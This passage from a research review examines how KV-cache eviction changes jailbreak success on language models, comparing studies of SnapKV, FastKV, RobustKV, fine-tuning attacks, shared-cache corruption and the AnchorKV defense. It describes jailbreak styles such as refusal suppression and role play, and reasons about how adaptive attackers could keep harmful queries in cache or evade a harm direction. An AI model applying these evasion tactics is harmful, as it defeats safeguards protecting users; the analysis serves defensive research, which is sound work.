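Ni and Lao attribute the rise to partial eviction, which removes the evidence of harm that would have made the model refuse. Eviction can help or hinder an attacker because a harmful query contains both the description of what to produce and the reason to refuse. In the invented request from earlier, "Explain how to pick the lock on a neighbor's door", evicting "pick" and "lock" leaves the attacker with nothing useful. If only "neighbor's" is evicted, the request looks like an ordinary question about locks, but the answer is just as useful to a burglar.

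Ni and Lao don't report which tokens FastKV dropped, so this account is unconfirmed, as is Ma and colleagues' account of the reverse effect. But the two-jobs view fits a result from Ni and Lao's own defense, where evicting more of the tokens that resemble harmful requests lowered the attack success rate, up to a point. Removing only part of a request may be worse than leaving it alone or removing it thoroughly.

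Ma and colleagues also found a case where compression weakened a model's safety. CAM, a compressor that merges tokens, raised the success rate of the in-context attack on Llama 2 from 0% to as much as 34%. Merging in the first layer alone raised it to 6%, and merging in the first two layers raised it to 34%. SnapKV left the rate at 0%, so the damage came from merging tokens. Compression can also weaken instructions unrelated to the attack. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* tested five methods, including SnapKV and H2O, and found that some instructions in a prompt lose their effect much faster than others, until the model effectively ignores them. This could happen to a safety instruction in the system prompt.

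### How much the judge matters

Ni and Lao judged replies by refusal keywords, the method that Ma and colleagues had rejected for compressed models. The rise under FastKV could therefore partly reflect a change in how the model refuses.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, show how much keyword scoring can understate refusals after eviction. They gave models 200 plain harmful requests, each after about 2,000 tokens of neutral filler, and scored the same replies with a keyword list and a trained classifier. The main eviction rule kept the first four tokens and the last 30% of the prompt. On Qwen2.5-3B, eviction lowered the keyword refusal rate from 98.0% to 80.5%, while the classifier's rate went from 99.0% to 99.5%. On Llama-3.2-3B, the keyword rate fell from 96% to 39%, but the classifier still counted every reply as a refusal. A human annotator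 checked 56 of the Qwen replies on which the two methods disagreed, and agreed with the classifier on 53. Most were soft refusals, in which the model declined to help without using a standard phrase.

This makes a keyword artifact plausible in Ni and Lao's results but doesn't establish one. Chen and colleagues used no jailbreak wrappers, and the gap disappeared without the long filler. It also disappeared under SnapKV, which, like FastKV, selects tokens by attention. Some of the lost refusals were real. On a different set of 200 harmful requests, the refusal rate measured by the classifier also fell, from 97.0% to 92.5%.

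The two main studies of eviction and jailbreaks differ in nearly every respect that could affect the result:

| | Ma and colleagues, SnapKV | Ni and Lao, FastKV |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | GCG, ReNeLLM, ciphers, in-context | AdvPrompter |
| Models | Llama 2, Vicuna, Mistral, Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.1 |
| Amount kept | 32 to 1,024 tokens, or 10% to 50% | 25% |
| Where tokens disappear | Separately in each head | From all layers above a chosen one |
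| Judge | Model grade of ten out of ten | No refusal phrase |
| Change in attack success | Mostly down, sometimes none | Up |

Keyword matching tends to overstate attack success, while a ten-out-of-ten rule tends to understate it. Scoring both sets of replies with both judges would show how much of the disagreement comes from the judges.

RobustKV also evicts much less than either compressor, keeping 80% of the prompt. In the cipher tests by Ma and colleagues, raising SnapKV's budget from 10% to 50% of the prompt restored most of the lost attack success on Vicuna and Qwen2.5. Ni and Lao report that SnapKV also gave little protection in the RobustKV paper's own tests. If RobustKV does much better while evicting fewer tokens, the advantage has to come from which tokens it evicts, and the most obvious difference is that it uses a single ranking across all heads.

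## Tests in which the attacker changes what the model attends to

Ma and colleagues built their GCG suffixes on models with full caches, so the search did not optimize for keeping the harmful query in the cache. An attacker who knows that a model uses RobustKV would try to prevent the query from ranking in the bottom 20% of tokens, which RobustKV evicts. An attack designed to defeat a known defense is called an adaptive attack. It is a much harder test than a fixed set of old jailbreaks, because a defense that depends on attackers not knowing about it stops working once they find out.

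### The evasiveness dilemma

According to RobustKV, an attacker who changes what the model attends to faces a dilemma, which Ni and Lao report under the name "evasiveness dilemma". The attacker needs the harmful query to stay in the cache and the model not to refuse it. Raising the model's attention to the query helps keep it in the cache but makes a refusal more likely, while lowering attention helps avoid a refusal but makes eviction more likely.

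The argument holds only if no level of attention both survives eviction and escapes refusal. Suppose a single number x measures the model's attention to the query. RobustKV keeps the query if x is above a cutoff e, and the model refuses if x is above a second cutoff r. The attack then works whenever

$$e < x < r$$

If e is 0.3 and r is 0.2, the model refuses every query that survives. If r is 0.5, any value between 0.3 and 0.5 defeats the defense. Whether the attacker faces a dilemma therefore depends on where the two cutoffs lie, which has to be measured. Real models also refuse with some probability rather than at a sharp cutoff, so an attack may occasionally succeed even when r is below e, and attackers can retry.

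There is some correlational evidence that models refuse more often when they attend more to the query. Hu and colleagues found that strengthening two defenses raised attention to the query and lowered the attack success rate. *DETAM* (2025), which describes a defense that adjusts selected attention heads, reports that the model attends more to the user's actual request, relative to the jailbreak text, when the defense succeeds than when it fails.

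*AttnGCG* (2024) reports that attention to the suffix rises throughout a GCG search, while attention to the request mostly falls. Adding an explicit goal of drawing attention to the suffix made the attack stronger, so attackers can optimize attention directly. But RobustKV is meant to exploit this same shift in attention, so it might block this attack more easily.

The weak point is the single number x. RobustKV combines the scores from every head, then decides what to evict by how each query token ranks against the other tokens in the prompt. Refusal may depend on something else, such as the total attention on the query or the attention of a few particular heads. *DETAM* reports that the choice of heads strongly affected how well its defense worked, which suggests that some heads matter much more than others. A query could therefore rank safely above the bottom 20% on average and still receive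 little attention from the heads that lead to a refusal.

A query's tokens can also rank high even when their total attention is low, as in the earlier example of a suffix in which five tokens take most of the attention. RobustKV would keep that query, and the model might not refuse it. The e in the formula also depends on the attention the wrapper's tokens receive, and the attacker writes the wrapper.

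### Objections without an attack

One of Ni and Lao's two objections is that RobustKV relies on attention rank, which an adaptive attacker can manipulate. This is true, but RobustKV's dilemma argument already accepts that attackers can change the rank, and claims that the model will refuse if they do. The objection succeeds only if attackers can change the rank without making refusals much more likely.

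Their other objection is that low attention to the harmful query is an observed pattern, not a necessary consequence of how jailbreaks work. They suggest that role-play prompts might raise attention to the query, but they offer no measurements. The available evidence suggests the opposite, since AutoDAN's templates were developed from a role-play prompt, and Hu and colleagues found that attention to the query fell as those templates took effect. Other role-play prompts may behave differently.

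Neither objection is an attack on RobustKV, and no independent team appears to have published an adaptive prompt attack on it. Such a test would need an attacker who knows the model's design and parameters but can reach the deployed system only through prompts. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) assume this kind of attacker for their own attention-based defense in *AttentionSwitch*. For RobustKV, the attacker should also know the eviction rule.

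The most useful result would be a count of prompts in each of four outcomes, based on whether the query stayed in the cache and whether the model complied. If the dilemma holds, attackers will find it very hard to write prompts whose query stays in the cache and gets an answer. An attack success rate alone can't test this because it doesn't distinguish queries that RobustKV evicted from queries that the model refused.

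### When the attacker can fine-tune the model

In the closest published test, the attacker has much more power. Jiang and Pan consider a company that lets customers fine-tune its model (train it further on their own examples). A malicious customer mixes harmful examples into an ordinary dataset, fine-tunes the model, and then sends it harmful requests.

In the RobustKV test, the model was Llama-2-7B-Chat and the ordinary data came from AGNews. In Jiang and Pan's standard setup, the customer uploads 1,000 examples, so a 10% harmful share means 100 harmful ones. They used four kinds of request:

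- A direct attack states the harmful query with no wrapper.
- Prefix injection tells the model to begin its answer with an enthusiastic agreement.
- Role play asks the model to answer as a character without restrictions.
- Refusal suppression forbids apologies, disclaimers and words common in refusals.

A moderation model judged the replies, so these results don't depend on refusal keywords. The last column below comes from a separate experiment by Jiang and Pan that used the same model, dataset and harmful share.

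| Attack | RobustKV, before fine-tuning | RobustKV, after fine-tuning | No added defense, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.7% | 57.7% | 67.0% |
| Prefix injection | 3.0% | 64.5% | 73.0% |
| Role play | 1.3% | 31.7% | 72.9% |
| Refusal suppression | 5.2% | 62.5% | 66.9% |

Jiang and Pan don't specify which fine-tuned model they combined with RobustKV, so the last column is only a probable match. The main alternative is a version they had given extra safety training before the attack. But direct requests succeeded against that version only 11.1% of the time, so RobustKV would have had to raise that rate about fivefold to reach 57.7%. This is unlikely because RobustKV never raised the success rate in their other comparisons.

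Much of the jump between the first two columns may come from fine-tuning weakening the model's own safety training, rather than from RobustKV failing. The table has no results for the undefended model before fine-tuning. Llama-2-7B-Chat refuses many harmful requests without any added defense, especially direct ones, so the low starting figures could be due more to the model than to eviction. Jiang and Pan saw a similar jump without RobustKV. Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo raised the success rate of prefix injection from 15% to 54%.

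The last two columns are more informative about RobustKV itself. If they do match, RobustKV stopped more than half of the role-play attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but only 7% to 14% of the others. Jiang and Pan's tests with RepNoise and Vaccine, the two training-based defenses, show the same pattern. These tests isolate RobustKV's effect, because each pair differs only in whether the model also used RobustKV.

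| Attack | RepNoise | RepNoise and RobustKV | Vaccine | Vaccine and RobustKV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3.4% | 2.6% | 13.9% | 13.2% |
| Prefix injection | 58.7% | 41.1% | 61.8% | 59.9% |
| Role play | 25.7% | 5.9% | 39.9% | 22.9% |
| Refusal suppression | 67.6% | 56.6% | 60.1% | 56.6% |

RobustKV lowered the success rate in all eight cases, with the largest drop under role play. This is the opposite of what one would expect from Ni and Lao's role-play objection, but Jiang and Pan tested only one role-play template and used fine-tuned models.

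The small effect on direct attacks is expected, because no wrapper draws the model's attention away from the query, and evicting a fifth of a short prompt leaves most of the request in place.

RobustKV's weaker result against refusal suppression is harder to explain. The refusal-suppression wrapper is nearly 100 words long, while the role-play wrapper is about 40. If each word counts as one token and the system prompt is ignored, a 15-word request would give RobustKV about 22 evictions under refusal suppression and 11 under role play. RobustKV could therefore have removed the whole request under refusal suppression, yet it stopped far fewer attacks there than under role play. It must have used many of its evictions on other words, or the model must have produced harmful text without the full request.

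Jiang and Pan favor the first explanation, that fine-tuning on harmful examples teaches the model to attend closely to harmful tokens, so RobustKV keeps them. They give an example of a request that RobustKV rarely evicts under refusal suppression, but don't report how many tokens it evicts before and after fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning could defeat RobustKV even if attention didn't change. The evasiveness dilemma depends on the model refusing a harmful query that it attends to strongly. Once fine-tuning has removed most refusals, the attacker no longer needs to keep attention on the query low. In the earlier notation, fine-tuning raises r so far that the model answers almost any query that survives eviction. Jiang and Pan's figures don't separate this effect from a change in attention, and both may have contributed.

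RobustKV is designed to stop malicious prompts sent to a model whose training the attacker can't change. Its failure here is a reason not to rely on it alone where customers can fine-tune a model, but it doesn't show that an attacker limited to prompts could defeat it.

### Corrupted entries in a shared cache

A second test gives the attacker an unusual way to get high attention from the model. To save time, some services reuse cache entries from one user's text when the same text appears in another user's prompt. *HIJACKKV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can exploit this to corrupt the shared entries, so that the model gives other users wrong answers even though their prompts contain no malicious text.

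Zhang and colleagues tested whether RobustKV and CachePrune, two defenses that delete cache entries, could stop the attack. CachePrune targets entries linked to particular neurons to stop hidden instructions from taking over a model. A targeted attack counted as successful only if the model gave the specific wrong answer the attacker had chosen. The targeted attacks still worked 79% of the time when half of the cache was evicted, although RobustKV usually evicts only 20%. The researchers attribute RobustKV's failure to the high attention the corrupted entries received.

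These tests used question answering rather than jailbreaks, so they are weak evidence of how often RobustKV would stop a harmful request. They show that malicious content can rank high and stay in the cache. As with the fine-tuned model, high attention did not disadvantage the attacker, because an ordinary question contains nothing for a model to refuse. The evasiveness dilemma therefore offers no protection in either setting.

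Given this result, the version of RobustKV that Zhang and colleagues tested probably deleted entries and left the others unchanged. If it had recomputed every remaining entry from the user's own text, as Jiang and Pan's description could imply, it should have removed the corruption.

### Ranking tokens by the direction of their keys

Ni and Lao wanted a signal that an attacker couldn't change just by shifting the model's attention. Their defense, AnchorKV, modifies the FastKV compressor so that compression also depends on whether a token's key resembles those in harmful prompts.

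They first paired harmful requests with harmless ones of similar wording. For example, a request for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities became a request for one that finds and patches them. They ran both sets through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and averaged the keys in one middle layer. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gave a direction in the space of keys, the "harm anchor". A token gets a high harm score if its key points strongly along this direction.

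Among 104 harmful and 104 harmless test prompts, a randomly chosen harmful prompt would have a higher average harm score than a randomly chosen harmless one 99.6% of the time. All the prompts came from AdvBench or from rewrites of it, so the score may separate the two groups less well for other kinds of request.

AnchorKV then lowers the retention score of suspicious tokens:

$$\text{score}_t = a_t - \lambda\,\bar{a}\,h_t$$

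Here a_t is FastKV's attention-based importance for token t, and ā is the average importance over the prompt, excluding the most recent tokens, which FastKV always keeps. h_t is the token's harm score above a set threshold, and is zero for tokens below it. λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the average importance is 0.02 and a token has an importance of 0.03 and an h_t of 0.1. At a strength of 10, the penalty is 0.02 and the token's score falls to 0.01. At 300, the penalty is 0.6, far larger than any normal difference in attention.

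Ni and Lao tested this with AdvPrompter, using one random seed and a judge based on refusal keywords. In their LongBench test, the model scored 49.23 with a full cache.

| Penalty strength | ASR | LongBench average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain FastKV) | 0.68 | 47.64 |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 47.55 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 47.48 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 46.57 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 44.81 |
| 300 | 0.78 | 43.68 |

A moderate penalty cut the success rate from 0.68 to 0.13 and lowered the LongBench score by about one point. At very high strengths the defense failed, and at 300 the model did worse than with plain FastKV. Ni and Lao attribute this to the penalty removing so much of the prompt's essential content that the model falls back on stock responses. Some of the rebound may come from the judge. One stock response they describe is a list of mental-health resources, which a keyword judge would count as a successful attack if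 it contained no refusal phrase.

AnchorKV is less independent of attention than intended. To protect the main content of a prompt, it exempts the first four tokens and the 30% of tokens with the highest attention scores from the penalty. An attacker who could push the harmful query into that top 30% would avoid the penalty, whatever the direction of its keys.

With this exemption, the penalty also could not change which tokens FastKV kept at the 25% retention rate used in Ni and Lao's first experiment. Every token FastKV selected by attention would fall inside the exempt 30%, so the penalty could only lower the scores of tokens it was going to drop anyway. Since the success rate did change, the penalty tests must have used a different retention rate or exemption, or code that differs from the published rule.

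Ni and Lao compared AnchorKV with a full cache and with plain FastKV, but not with RobustKV, so there is no evidence on which defense works better. Their reported tests also don't include an attacker who optimizes against the harm anchor. Such an attacker could look for wording that keeps the meaning of a request but moves its keys away from the harmful direction.
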